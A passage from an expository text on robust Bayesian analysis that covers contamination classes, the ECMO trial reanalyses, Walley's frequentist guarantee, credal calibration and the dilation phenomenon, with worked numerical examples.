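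Kass and Greenhouse (1989), in *Comment*, asked whether the first stage justified ending randomization. They imagined a cautious but reasonable skeptic who at first had no preference between the treatments, since otherwise randomizing would have been unethical. They computed the posterior under 84 priors that such a person might hold. Each combined one of six priors for the treatment effect with one of seven priors for the level of survival. The treatment effect was the log odds ratio for survival on ECMO versus conventional therapy, and five of its six priors were centered on no effect.

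The historical patients posed a problem. If they had been comparable with the patients in the trial, the trial would not have needed a control group, so Kass and Greenhouse gave them reduced weight in several ways. The following results use a Cauchy prior for the treatment effect that gives a probability of one half to an odds ratio between 1/3 and 3:

| Prior for the average level of survival in the two groups | Probability that ECMO is better | Probability that it improves the odds by more than 3 to 2 |
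|---|---|---|
| Historical patients at full weight | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Equal mixture of the historical and uniform priors | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Cauchy, centered on 50% survival | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Uniform | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Kass and Greenhouse also tried a more pessimistic prior, under which ECMO had a 75% chance of being worse. The least favorable result was then a 0.67 probability that ECMO is better. They judged the evidence "by no means overwhelming" but probably sufficient to end randomization. They admitted that both the skeptic's prior and the probability at which the skeptic would state a preference were somewhat arbitrary.

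Checking the conclusion under 84 priors shows only that it holds for those 84. In *Robust Bayesian methods for monitoring clinical trials*, Greenhouse and Wasserman (1995) used a class of priors instead of a list, and showed with two published trials how the resulting bounds could help a committee decide whether to stop a trial early. According to Fúquene and colleagues, this was an ε-contamination class.

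Applying the reverse procedure to the ECMO data takes only a few lines. Let the base prior make the two survival rates independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The posterior probability that ECMO is better is then 0.977. The marginal likelihood of the observed sequence of outcomes is 0.0000433, and the highest likelihood without any advantage for ECMO is 0.0000567, which occurs when both treatments save 15 infants in 19, or 79%. The critical sizes are:

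| Probability required to stop | Critical ε | Critical k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.021 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.062 | 4.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.14 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 43 |

The worst contamination here represents the belief that ECMO makes no difference and that about four infants in five survive either way, which is not a bizarre view. A committee that requires a probability of 0.90 must therefore decide whether one of its members could give about 6% of the prior probability to that belief.

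The pessimistic prior shows why the conversion rule gives only a minimum. It lowers the prior probability that ECMO is better from 0.5 to 0.25, for which the rule gives ε = 0.5 or k = 3. But a ratio bound of 3 around the uniform prior keeps the posterior probability above 0.93, and the pessimistic prior lowers it to 0.67, so that class excludes the pessimistic prior. Including it requires a k of at least 21, because it also concentrates probability on small differences between the treatments.

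In an earlier ECMO trial, published in 1985, all 11 infants on ECMO survived and the one infant on conventional therapy died. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, calculate a probability of 0.989 that ECMO is better under uniform priors. The probability is above 0.99 under a prior, based on historical data, that puts survival under conventional therapy at about 20%. They conclude that the prior affects the size of the estimated benefit but not its direction. Both priors treat the two survival rates as independent, so neither represents someone who suspects the rates are equal. The reverse procedure allows for that suspicion and largely supports their conclusion. The critical ε is 0.11 for a required probability of 0.90 and 0.56 for a required probability of one half.

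### Asking for the judgment that would narrow the range most

If the range is too wide for a decision, the analyst can ask the expert another question. Berger included this procedure, called interactive elicitation, in the 1994 overview, and Moreno and colleagues developed it for contamination classes. They first allow contamination in one interval at a time to find which interval contributes most to the range's width. They then find the split of that interval that would reduce the width most, and ask the expert for the probability of each part.

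In their test of θ ≤ 0, with fixed quartiles and ε = 0.2, the posterior probability of the hypothesis at x = 0 ranges from 0.39 to 0.61. Most of that width comes from the middle interval, as it did at x = 1, and the best place to split the interval is at 0. If the expert gives each half a probability of 0.25, as the base prior does, the range shrinks to between 0.46 and 0.54.

In the ECMO trial, the worst contamination assumes 79% survival under conventional therapy, so clinicians should be asked how high that rate could be. If they can rule out contaminations with a rate above 70%, the critical ε for a required probability of 0.90 rises from 0.062 to 0.088. It rises to 0.24 with a limit of 60% and to 0.66 with a limit of 50%, so this one answer could determine whether the conclusion is robust. But 6 of the 10 infants on conventional therapy survived, and a clinician who insists on a limit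 of 50% is relying heavily on historical patients whom Kass and Greenhouse had good reason to discount.

Critics can object that the procedure encourages analysts to stop at a convenient answer, since they see the data, choose questions for their effect on the result, and stop when the range looks narrow enough. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that the class then depends on the data, and reply that some dependence is inherent in moving from samples back to priors. This is true, but it does not show that the dependence is harmless.

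If the class already contains every prior that the expert could hold, each honest answer only removes priors from it. Later ranges therefore lie inside earlier ones, and further questions cannot overturn a conclusion that holds over the whole current range. Once the analyst has such a conclusion, it is safe to stop asking questions, whatever the reason for stopping.

The protection disappears if the initial class was too small. Suppose the expert in the example gives the interval from −0.954 to 0 a probability of 0.15 and the interval from 0 to 0.954 a probability of 0.35. With ε = 0.2, the original class allowed only 0.20 to 0.30 for the first interval. Rescaling the base prior to match the new answers gives the hypothesis a posterior probability between 0.31 and 0.39 at x = 0, almost entirely below the range the analyst would have reported after stopping one question earlier. Each new answer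 is therefore also a test of ε, and the analyst should ask some questions that could contradict the class, even when the range is already narrow.

An expert who knows the data and the desired conclusion may also give dishonest answers to support that conclusion, and an analyst who keeps only the favorable answers adds to the bias. Drug regulators address this by having sponsors fix the prior in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), asks sponsors to specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol, simulate plausible degrees of conflict between the prior and the data, and consider pessimistic assumptions about the treatment.

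Interactive elicitation can meet much the same demand if the analyst runs it on hypothetical data before the trial. In the example from Moreno and colleagues, the best point to ask about next was θ = 0 for all four readings they considered, so the analyst could have asked about it before taking any measurement.

### The regress objection

Critics can ask why anyone should trust an exact value of ε more than the single exact prior that robust Bayesians say nobody can justify. Giving a range for ε doesn't answer them, because the limits of the range would also need justifying, as would the limits of any ranges given for those limits.

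I. J. Good, who accepted probabilities about probabilities, replied that judgments become vaguer at each higher level but that the vagueness matters less. He thought an analyst should stop when further analysis is no longer worth the effort. However, the vagueness does not matter less for every class. In the normal example with arbitrary contamination, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the lower bound on the 95% interval's probability from 0.91 to 0.86 to 0.77 at x = 1, and from 0.71 to 0.55 to 0.36 at x = 3. Varying the variance of a normal prior from 1 to 4 keeps that probability between 0.90 and 0.96 at x = 3, so the second-level choice of ε matters far more there than the first-level choice of variance.

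Another reply uses Berger's standard that a good answer should hold approximately for any reasonable prior. By this standard, the edge of the class matters only if the answer changes near it. If a conclusion holds up to ε = 0.4 and nobody defends a value above 0.2, choosing between 0.1 and 0.2 doesn't affect it. Using a single prior also involves choosing ε, since it amounts to setting ε = 0. The Purdue thesis *Robust Bayesian Analysis with Epsilon-Contaminated Classes (Unimodal)* goes further and holds that analysts can realistically elicit prior information only as a class. However, this reply doesn't apply to the conclusion at x = 3, whose critical ε of 0.028 is below any value in common use.

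Walley rejects the assumption behind the regress, that an exact prior exists and the class is an estimate of it. As Pericchi reports, Walley showed that a person's behavior can be coherent (roughly, safe from combinations of bets that guarantee a loss) without arbitrarily fine distinctions between probabilities. Lower and upper probabilities measure how far a person will commit, and wider bounds mean a weaker commitment. This removes the infinite sequence of further uncertainties, but someone still has to choose the bounds, and two cautious people can choose differently.

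An expert can dispute a choice of ε or k because each implies limits on probabilities that the expert has stated. The objection would be much stronger if nobody could interpret these numbers. Functional derivatives, which measure the effect of infinitesimal changes to the prior, are hard to interpret, and Moreno and colleagues see this as their main drawback. They cite Berger's reply to Gustafson and Wasserman, in the discussion published with the 1994 overview, as an example, and so use derivatives only to compare one interval with another.

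In 2009, Fúquene and colleagues recommended using a single heavy-tailed prior, which avoids having to size a class. They observed that nonparametric classes did not appear to have had much impact in practice. In their textbook example, the prior mean for a drug's response rate is about 20%, and 16 of 20 patients respond. The standard beta prior gives a posterior mean of 54%, far from both the prior mean and the observed 80%. A Cauchy prior on the log-odds gives a posterior much closer to the data. The analyst must still choose the location and scale of that prior.

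The regress objection is therefore right that ε is a judgment and that the result can depend heavily on it. The reverse procedure makes that judgment easier, since the expert only has to say whether the critical size is plausible. But it still relies on the same expert whose reliability is in question. An expert whose overconfidence made the prior too narrow will probably also understate how wrong it could be, and asking that expert more questions may not reveal the mistake.

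## Setting the size from data or from error rates

An analyst who does not trust an expert to judge ε can base it on the data, which give some indication of how well the base prior predicted them. Alternatively, the analyst can set a limit on how often the method may reach a false conclusion over many uses, and choose the smallest class that stays within that limit.

### The prior that fits best

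Ordinary maximum likelihood selects the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. I. J. Good's type-II maximum likelihood applies the same idea to priors. The analyst finds the member of the class with the highest marginal likelihood m(x|π) and then uses it as if it were the only prior. Berger and Berliner devoted more of their 1986 paper to this procedure than to posterior ranges.

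For a contaminated prior, the marginal likelihood is (1 − ε)m0 + ε∫f(x|θ)q(dθ), where m0 is the marginal likelihood under the base prior. Only the integral depends on q. As in Huber's upper bound, it is largest when q puts all its mass on the best-fitting value θ̂. The resulting posterior gives that single value the weight

λ = ε f(x|θ̂) / [(1 − ε)m0 + ε f(x|θ̂)]

and gives the remaining 1 − λ to the base posterior.

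In the normal example, θ̂ is the reading. With ε = 0.1, λ is 0.19 at x = 1, 0.46 at x = 3 and almost exactly 1 at x = 10. The posterior means are 0.73, 2.46 and 10.00, compared with 0.67, 2.00 and 6.67 under the base prior. The posterior mean therefore stays close to its value under the expert's prior when the data agree with that prior, but moves to the reading when they conflict strongly, much as it does with the Cauchy prior.

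However, we cannot choose ε by maximizing the marginal likelihood. A larger ε allows every prior that a smaller one allows, so the highest marginal likelihood never falls as ε grows. In the normal example, it rises until ε = 1, where the prior is a point mass at the reading and no longer reflects the expert's opinion.

The data provide more information about ε when many unknown quantities share one prior, as in empirical Bayes methods. Suppose a factory measures 1,000 components, each with its own θ, and 60 readings lie more than 5 from zero. The base prior predicts about four. Ignoring sampling error, at least 5.6% of the components must come from some other distribution, so ε must be at least 0.056. The data give only a lower limit because contamination that resembled the base prior could not be detected from the readings.

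### Using the data twice

The usual objection to type-II maximum likelihood is that the analyst uses the data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. This can do harm, as in a lottery with 100 tickets that is either fair or rigged so that one particular ticket must win. The base prior assigns probability 1 to a fair lottery, and ε = 0.1.

Suppose ticket 37 wins. The hypothesis that someone rigged the lottery for ticket 37 fits perfectly, so the selected prior puts the whole 0.1 on it. The posterior probability of a fair lottery is then 0.9 × 0.01/(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.083. Any other winning ticket would give the same number, so the analyst knows before the draw that the probability will fall from 0.9 to 0.083. The sensible answer is 0.9, which the analyst would get by spreading the 0.1 evenly over the 100 kinds of rigging before the draw.

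In the normal example, the harm shows up as false precision. An analyst can avoid it with a hierarchical model, which treats the location of the contaminating mass as another unknown, gives it a distribution, and averages over that distribution instead of maximizing. If the location has distribution N(0, 100), the contamination q is simply N(0, 100). The two analyses compare as follows, with ε = 0.1 in both:

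| Reading | Type-II: weight of contamination | Type-II: posterior mean and standard deviation | Hierarchical: weight of contamination | Hierarchical: posterior mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.67, 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 2.46, 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.07, 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.00, 0.002 | 1.00 | 9.90, 0.995 |

At x = 10, an instrument with a standard error of 1 appears to have measured θ to within a few thousandths, but this apparent accuracy comes entirely from the choice of prior.

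In *Applications and Limitations of Robust Bayesian Bounds and Type II MLE*, Bayarri and Berger (1994) found a "disturbing difference" of this general kind between a hierarchical analysis and robust Bayesian bounds. It also arises with type-II maximum likelihood. Another of their three examples of limitations was a paranormal experiment. They also applied the bounds to outlier detection and to an automatic Ockham's razor (a built-in preference for simpler models).

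The bounds and the type-II answer go wrong in the same cases because they use the same prior. For any interval that contains the best-fitting value, Huber's upper bound comes from a contamination concentrated at that value, which is also the type-II prior. The type-II posterior probability of the 95% interval at x = 3 is therefore 0.973, the top of the range from 0.552 to 0.973. This number is correct as an upper bound, but it is the most optimistic single answer in the class.

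Restricting the shape of q removes most of the false precision. If q must be symmetric and unimodal about zero, the best-fitting contamination at x = 10 is uniform between about −11.8 and 11.8, and the posterior has mean 9.9 and standard deviation 0.92. An analyst who wants a single answer from a contamination class should restrict q in this way, or average over contaminations as the hierarchical model does.

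### A guarantee for every true value

Walley instead chose the size of the class to provide a frequentist guarantee, which limits how often a method would mislead if people used it repeatedly, whatever the true parameter value. Bayesian conclusions usually lack this guarantee, but they satisfy the likelihood principle, which holds that conclusions should depend on the data only through the likelihood function and not, for instance, on the rule the experimenter used to decide when to stop. Walley showed that a sufficiently large contamination class provides the guarantee and still satisfies the principle, a combination many statisticians had thought impossible.

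The procedure is to reject a hypothesis when its posterior upper probability is at most α. In other words, the analyst rejects it only if every prior in the class makes it that improbable. The analyst also sets a limit α0, the largest α for which the guarantee has to hold. Walley proved that if

ε ≥ 1/(2 − α0),

the chance of rejecting the true value is at most α, for every α up to α0 and every true value. With α0 = 0.1, which matches the usual practice of ignoring p-values above 0.1, the threshold is 10/19, or about 0.53. It is not sensitive to α0: the threshold is 0.51 for α0 = 0.05 and 0.56 for α0 = 0.2.

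The proof starts from the prior that puts the whole contamination on the true value θ. Its posterior probability for θ cannot exceed the upper probability, so

upper probability of θ ≥ ε f(x|θ) / [(1 − ε)m0(x) + ε f(x|θ)].

If the analyst rejects θ, the left side is at most α, and therefore so is the right side. Rearranging gives

f(x|θ) ≤ c × m0(x), where c = [(1 − ε)/ε] × [α/(1 − α)].

The true value θ is thus rejected only when the data x satisfy f(x|θ) ≤ c·m0(x), where m0 is the distribution of the data under the base prior. The chance of rejection is the sum of f(x|θ) over all data that lead to rejection, which is at most c times the sum of m0(x) over the same data. Because m0 is a probability distribution, that second sum is at most one, so the chance of a false rejection is at most c.

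Finally, c must be no larger than α, which requires (1 − ε)/ε ≤ 1 − α. This condition is strictest at α = α0, where it becomes ε ≥ 1/(2 − α0).

The argument uses the base prior only through m0, and requires only that m0 be a distribution that gives the observed data a positive density. A base prior concentrated on one value would suffice if that value could have produced any of the possible data. The argument uses the sampling model only as the distribution of the data under the true θ. The stopping rule does not matter, since the posterior does not depend on it and the proof works for any rule.

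The guarantee also holds for sets of values. If a set A contains the true value, the upper probability of A is at least that of the true value, so an analyst who rejects A would also reject the true value. Therefore, a set with posterior probability of at least 95% under every prior in the class is also a 95% confidence set, provided α0 is at least 0.05.

Martin (2023), in *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media*, connects a closely related result of Walley's to e-values, which are nonnegative measures of evidence whose average is at most one when the hypothesis is true. The ratio m0(x)/f(x|θ) is an e-value for θ. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 20 at most one time in twenty when θ is true, so rejecting θ when the ratio is 20 or more gives an error rate of at most 5%. With ε = 10/19, the contamination class requires a ratio of 21.1 to reject θ.

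### Why ε has to exceed one half

Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and has a uniform base prior. A warning light comes on with probability p if θ = 0.5 and with certainty otherwise. When the light is on, the upper probability of θ = 0.5 is εp/(1 − ε + εp).

With ε = 10/19 and p = 0.1, this equals 0.1. An analyst who rejects at 0.1 therefore rejects θ = 0.5 whenever the light is on. If θ = 0.5 is true, this happens 10% of the time, which is exactly the permitted rate. With any smaller ε, a slightly larger p would lead to the same rejection and push the error rate above 10%. Walley states more generally that no smaller threshold works for every sampling model when the parameter is continuous.

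If there are only r possible hypotheses and the base prior is uniform over them, the threshold falls to

ε ≥ (r − 2 + α0)/[(r − 1)(2 − α0)].

For two hypotheses and α0 = 0.1, the formula gives ε = 1/19. Although this ε is smaller, the upper probability of each hypothesis is still 9/19 + 1/19 = 10/19, because the base prior already gives each one half. For every r, the formula gives the ε that raises each hypothesis's prior upper probability to 1/(2 − α0).

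This points to the requirement behind the theorem. The proof works for any class in which, for each hypothesis, some prior fixed in advance gives that hypothesis a probability of at least 1/(2 − α0). For a density-ratio class around a uniform prior on r hypotheses, the upper prior probability of each is k/(k + r − 1), so k must be at least (r − 1)/(1 − α0). With α0 = 0.1, the sizes are:

| Number of hypotheses | Smallest ε | Smallest k |
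|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.053 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 110 |

For a continuous parameter, no k is large enough. A ratio bound cannot raise a probability of zero, so the analyst would reject the true value every time.

### What the guarantee costs

A class that satisfies the theorem gives every point hypothesis a prior upper probability above one half. In Walley's betting terms, the analyst is initially unwilling to bet against any exact value unless the odds are better than even. Data must overcome that reluctance before the method can reject a hypothesis, so the method has low power, meaning that it often fails to reject false hypotheses.

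In one of Walley's examples, a person draws marbles from a bag with replacement and gets five that are not red, then a red one. The hypothesis is that at least half of the marbles are red. The standard p-value is 0.109 if the person planned six draws and 0.031 if the plan was to stop at the first red marble. A uniform prior gives the hypothesis a posterior probability of 0.063. With ε = 10/19, its upper probability is 0.458 under either plan, which is hardly any evidence against the hypothesis. The upper probability falls to 0.112 after one red marble in ten draws and 0.042 after one in twelve.

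Walley also analyzed a clinical trial with the same outcomes as the 1985 ECMO trial. Published p-values for these data ran from 0.00049 to 0.62, depending on the test. Uniform priors give a probability of 0.011 that the old treatment is at least as good, which Walley considered unreasonably low because only one patient had received it. The contamination class gives an upper probability of 0.466, which may be of little use to a doctor even if 0.011 is too confident.

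For a normal mean, the 95% confidence intervals from this method are at least 1.25 times as wide as the standard ones. At x = 3 in the running example, the interval is 3 ± 3.18, compared with the standard 3 ± 1.96. With more data, both intervals shrink toward a point, but the standard interval shrinks slightly faster.

Part of this caution is a consequence of covering every possible sampling model. The next table shows the highest chance of rejecting the true value, first for one reading in the normal example and then over all sampling models, when the base prior is continuous:

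| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 10/19 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal example, rejecting at α = 0.05 | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| Normal example, rejecting at α = 0.10 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Any sampling model, rejecting at α = 0.05 | 47% | 4.7% |
| Any sampling model, rejecting at α = 0.10 | 100% | 10% |

The 100% figure arises because, with ε = 0.1, every individual value has a prior upper probability of exactly 0.1, so an analyst who rejects at 0.1 would reject all of them before seeing any data. In the normal example, however, the larger class makes false rejections less than a tenth as common as the analyst was willing to accept.

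A smaller class can be enough if the analyst needs protection only for certain questions. For a chance of success θ, Walley recommends the imprecise beta model, which consists of all beta(t, 1 − t) priors with t between 0 and 1. Its upper probability for a one-sided hypothesis, such as "at least half of the marbles are red", equals the p-value for a fixed number of trials. This upper probability is 0.109 for one red marble in six draws and 0.011 for one in ten, compared with 0.112 for the contamination class in the latter case.

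The false-rejection guarantee then holds for one-sided hypotheses under every monotone stopping rule. A rule is monotone if, whenever the experimenter would stop at some count of successes and failures, they would also stop at any count with at least as many of each. The common designs meet this condition, but some rules, such as stopping when successes and failures first differ by five, do not. The guarantee does not protect single values of θ, whose upper probability is always zero.

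Both methods assume, whatever the value of ε, that the true sampling model is one of those the analyst considered. The proof computes the chance of rejection from f(x|θ), so the bound does not apply if the data follow some other distribution. Walley suggests using upper and lower likelihood functions when the likelihood is uncertain.

### Why 0.53 and 0.1 do not conflict

The customary ε = 0.1 and Walley's 0.53, which is about five times larger, answer different questions. As a measure of elicitation error, ε = 0.1 describes a particular expert. Walley's value would be the same for a careless expert and an excellent one, because the guarantee has to hold even when the true value is one that the expert considered almost impossible.

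In the warning-light example, each number controls a different error rate. With ε = 0.1, p = 0.474 and a rejection threshold of 0.05, the upper probability of θ = 0.5 is 0.05 when the light is on, so the analyst rejects θ = 0.5. If θ = 0.5 is true, the analyst wrongly rejects it 47% of the time.

Suppose that the expert's ε is right, and θ = 0.5 in at most one case in ten. At the maximum, 100 out of 1,000 cases have θ = 0.5, and the light comes on in about 47 of them and in all 900 others. The analyst then rejects θ = 0.5 in about 947 cases and is wrong in 47, or 5%. About 95% of the rejections are therefore correct, in agreement with the posterior, even though the analyst rejects θ = 0.5 in nearly half of the cases where it is true.

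An analyst does not need an ε above one half if they care about how often a rejection is right and can defend the class as a description of how often each value of θ occurs. The error rate for each true value of θ matters more if one missed case would be a disaster or if nobody can say how often each value occurs. Quoting 0.53 as evidence that experts are usually wrong would be a mistake, as would claiming a 5% false-rejection rate for an analysis with ε = 0.1.

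### Later work on calibrated sets

A range of guarantees lies between these two standards, each holding on average for every prior in a chosen class. *Regularized e-processes* (Martin, 2024, revised 2025) develops such guarantees for experiments that the investigator may stop at any time. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a parameter value. If that value is true, the e-process has at most a chance α of being 1/α or more when the investigator stops. Martin increases the e-process at values that the investigator's prior knowledge makes doubtful, so that less data is needed to exclude them.

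The error rate is guaranteed to stay below α when the sampling model is combined with any prior in the credal set. If the set contains all priors, this is the usual guarantee, which holds for every true parameter value. A smaller set allows faster conclusions.

In one of Martin's illustrations, the investigator is 95% sure that θ exceeds 7, so the credal set contains every prior that gives values up to 7 a total probability of at most 0.05. The new guarantee can be much weaker than the old one. In an extreme case, the investigator could exclude all those values without collecting any data and be wrong at most 5% of the time on average, but would be wrong every time if θ were 6. The error rate is only as trustworthy as the prior knowledge behind it, so the choice of class matters again.

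*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) is more cautious. It recommends that people who use Bayesian methods pragmatically, without believing that their prior describes how the parameter arose, calibrate those methods so that their error rates hold for every true value of the parameter. An error rate that holds for every value also holds on average under any prior, so the analyst loses only efficiency.

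Machine learning researchers can rely more on data, because their credal sets usually contain predictions, such as several probability distributions over the possible labels of an image, and they have many past cases with known labels. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) calls such a set valid if it contains the true distribution for every input. Checking this directly requires the true distributions or many samples from each, so the paper tests a weaker property, whether some weighted average of the predictors is calibrated. The test can show that a set is invalid but cannot confirm that it is valid.

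*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that if the sets are not known to be valid, they give no formal guarantee about the predictions derived from them. The paper restores a guarantee with conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to adjust the size of the prediction sets until they reach the required coverage. The guarantee holds for new cases that are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information.

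There is still no standard way to build the sets. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) describes methods based on conformal prediction, ensembles of separately trained models and relative likelihood, which balance guarantees and practicality differently. It adds that retraining a large model even once is rarely feasible, which rules out many of the ensemble methods. Conformal calibration avoids retraining but requires a record of comparable cases with known outcomes, which an analyst with one unknown θ and one expert does not have.

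## When more data widen the range

Collecting more data usually helps when a posterior range is too wide for a decision, but with a class of priors, an observation can widen the range of an event's probability whatever is observed. The range of probabilities for a standard credible interval can also be much wider after a large sample than after a small one.

### Two fair coins

Suppose someone tosses two coins. Each lands heads with probability exactly one half, but nobody knows how the tosses depend on each other. The class therefore contains every joint distribution in which both coins are fair, including one where the coins always match and one where they always differ.

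Before the tosses, every prior in the class gives the second coin a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads. If the first coin lands heads, that probability becomes 1 under the prior in which the coins always match, 0 under the prior in which they always differ, and something in between under the others. The range is also 0 to 1 if the first coin lands tails, so either result widens the range from a single value to every value from 0 to 1.

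Statisticians call this effect dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) introduces it with the two coins. An observation dilates an event if, for every possible outcome, the new range of the event's probability contains the old range and is wider. This cannot happen with a single prior, because the prior probability is an average of the posterior probabilities, so if one outcome raises the probability, another must lower it. The same is true of each prior in a class, but the outcome that raises the probability under one prior can lower it under another.

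In an example from *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017), two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a clinical trial that gives treatment I to one and treatment II to the other by the toss of a fair coin. By symmetry, Oreta has an even chance of improving more than Tang. Once the result of the toss is known, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1, because the model doesn't specify how the treatments affect which patient improves more.

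### How much contamination causes dilation

For an ε-contamination class, Wasserman and Seidenfeld found exactly when dilation occurs. Let A be the event of interest, and suppose the observation shows whether B is true. Define

D = π0(A and B) − π0(A)π0(B),

which is zero if A and B are independent under the base prior. When B turns out to be true, the lower probability of A comes from a contamination that puts all its mass where B is true and A is false:

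(1 − ε)π0(A and B) / [(1 − ε)π0(B) + ε].

Before the observation, the lower probability was (1 − ε)π0(A). Comparing the two shows that the lower probability falls if ε exceeds D/[π0(A)π0(not B)]. The same comparison for the upper probability, and for the outcome "not B", gives three more conditions. Dilation occurs when ε is larger than all four of these numbers:

- D/[π0(A)π0(not B)]
- D/[π0(not A)π0(B)]
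- −D/[π0(A)π0(B)]
- −D/[π0(not A)π0(not B)]

Suppose half of all components are cracked, and a weak test is positive for 60% of cracked components and 40% of intact ones. Then D = 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, and the threshold is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the probability of a crack ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 before the test and from 0.49 to 0.67 after a positive result. With ε = 0.3, it ranges from 0.35 to 0.65 before the test, from 0.32 to 0.78 after a positive result, and from 0.22 to 0.68 after a negative one. A test that is right 80% of the time would raise the threshold to 0.6.

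If A and B are independent under the base prior, D is zero and any positive ε causes dilation. When the base prior is continuous, the analyst can find such a B for any event A with probability between 0 and 1. Since a continuous distribution can be cut at any point, B can consist of half of A and half of its complement, measured by probability.

For example, the size of θ is independent of its sign under the base prior N(0, 2). With ε = 0.1, the probability that θ is positive initially ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. If the analyst learns only whether θ is within 0.954 of zero, which has probability one half under the base prior, the range widens to 0.41 to 0.59 either way. If the analyst instead learns which of ten equally probable bands contains the size of θ, the range becomes 0.24 to 0.76, and with 100 bands it becomes 0.04 to 0.96. More detailed information widens the range further because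 each narrower band contains less of the base prior but could still contain all of the contamination.

Exact conditions for general classes have been harder to find. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed one in 2014 and revised it in 2015. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, disproved both versions with a class built from two distributions. The class meets both conditions, yet one outcome raises the lower probability of the event from 0.25 to 0.27. The condition that Wasserman and Seidenfeld gave for observations with two outcomes still holds.

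### Why density-ratio classes are immune

With a ratio bound k, the odds of any event can differ from the base odds by at most a factor of k, both before and after an observation. The lower probability of A therefore rises and falls with its base probability. Since π0(A) is an average of π0(A|B) and π0(A|not B), at least one outcome must raise the base probability or leave it unchanged. Dilation is impossible in either case, because the lower probability rises in the first and the range stays the same in the second.

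A density band with the same bounds does not have this protection. Take a uniform base prior on the interval from 0 to 1, with L = 0.5 and U = 2, and let A and B be independent events with probability one half each. Under the density band, the probability of A ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, with the lower limit set by the minimum density of 0.5 on A. Conditioning on either B or its complement widens the range to 0.2 to 0.8. The corresponding density-ratio class has k = 4 and gives 0.2 to 0.8 both before and after conditioning. The band's range starts narrower because the total prior mass is fixed at one, but conditioning on B removes that advantage, since mass can move between B and its complement.

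Wasserman and Seidenfeld proved that among neighborhoods of the uniform distribution that meet a regularity condition, only density-ratio classes, which limit the ratio of the highest density to the lowest, never dilate any event. The condition is that if the class contains a density, it also contains every density that takes the same values in a different arrangement. All the common neighborhoods meet it. Making another kind of neighborhood smaller does not prevent dilation, because dilation depends on the shape of the class.

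Wasserman and Seidenfeld use additional coin tosses to show that the immunity has a limit. Gong and Meng discuss an example by Andrew Gelman in which a boxer fights a wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin. Suppose the boxer's chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.8, and the coin is independent of the fight. Let F be the event that the coin lands heads and the boxer wins, or it lands tails and the wrestler wins. F has probability exactly 1/2, whatever the boxer's chance. If the coin lands heads, the probability of F ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, and if it lands tails, from 0.2 to 0.7, so the coin dilates F.

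A similar construction works for any event whose probability is not exact, though it needs a second, biased coin if the range of that probability does not include one half. A ratio bound therefore prevents dilation only if it also applies to the coin. An analyst who treats some coins as exactly fair and independent of everything else must accept either some dilation or exact probabilities for everything.

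### Paying to avoid free information

Dilation conflicts with a principle that most people find obvious, that free information is worth having before a decision. I. J. Good proved the principle in 1967 for a person with a single prior who maximizes expected utility. Bradley and Steele explain the proof in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016). Without the information, the person must choose one act for all outcomes. With it, the person can choose the best act for each outcome, so the average result is at least as good as that of any single act.

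They then give an example in which the principle fails for a class of priors. Two urns hold ten marbles each, and ten of the twenty marbles are black, but nobody knows how many black ones are in each urn. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the coin lands, black has probability exactly 1/2 and the bet has an expected value of 1. Once the bettor learns which urn was selected, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 1, so the expected value ranges from −1 to 3.

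A person who always chooses the act with the best worst-case expectation would accept the bet before learning which urn the coin selected, but refuse it afterward. Since refusing is worth 0, this person would pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out.

Changing one's mind after seeing the data can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose Y equals 1 with probability 0.9, but nobody knows how another variable X is related to it. A person who guesses that Y is 1 will be right 90% of the time. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) shows that after X is seen, whatever its value, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. A person who then guards against the worst case will guess at random and be right only half the time. That person would do better to commit in advance to guessing 1 and ignoring X, which would still be right 90% of the time.

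Bradley and Steele blame the decision rule and recommend a more permissive one, which excludes an act only if some other act is better under every member of the class. After the person learns the urn, this rule allows both betting and refusing. It sometimes permits a person to pay to avoid free information, but never requires it. This guarantee is weaker than Good's, and an analyst who needs a definite recommendation must still find another way to choose between the remaining acts.

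Constantinos Goutis, in a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, defended dilation, arguing that conditioning creates no new uncertainty. The analyst knew little from the start about how the two events were related, but the exact probability of each event hid this. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, and described dilation as a diagnostic for such hidden uncertainty. In the clinical trial, for example, it prompts the analyst to ask how the treatments compare.

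Goutis's reply explains the widening well, but it does not show what someone should do if they have to act before the expert answers. Asking the expert more questions can reduce the dilation, but not if, as Levi held, the class itself is the expert's state of belief.

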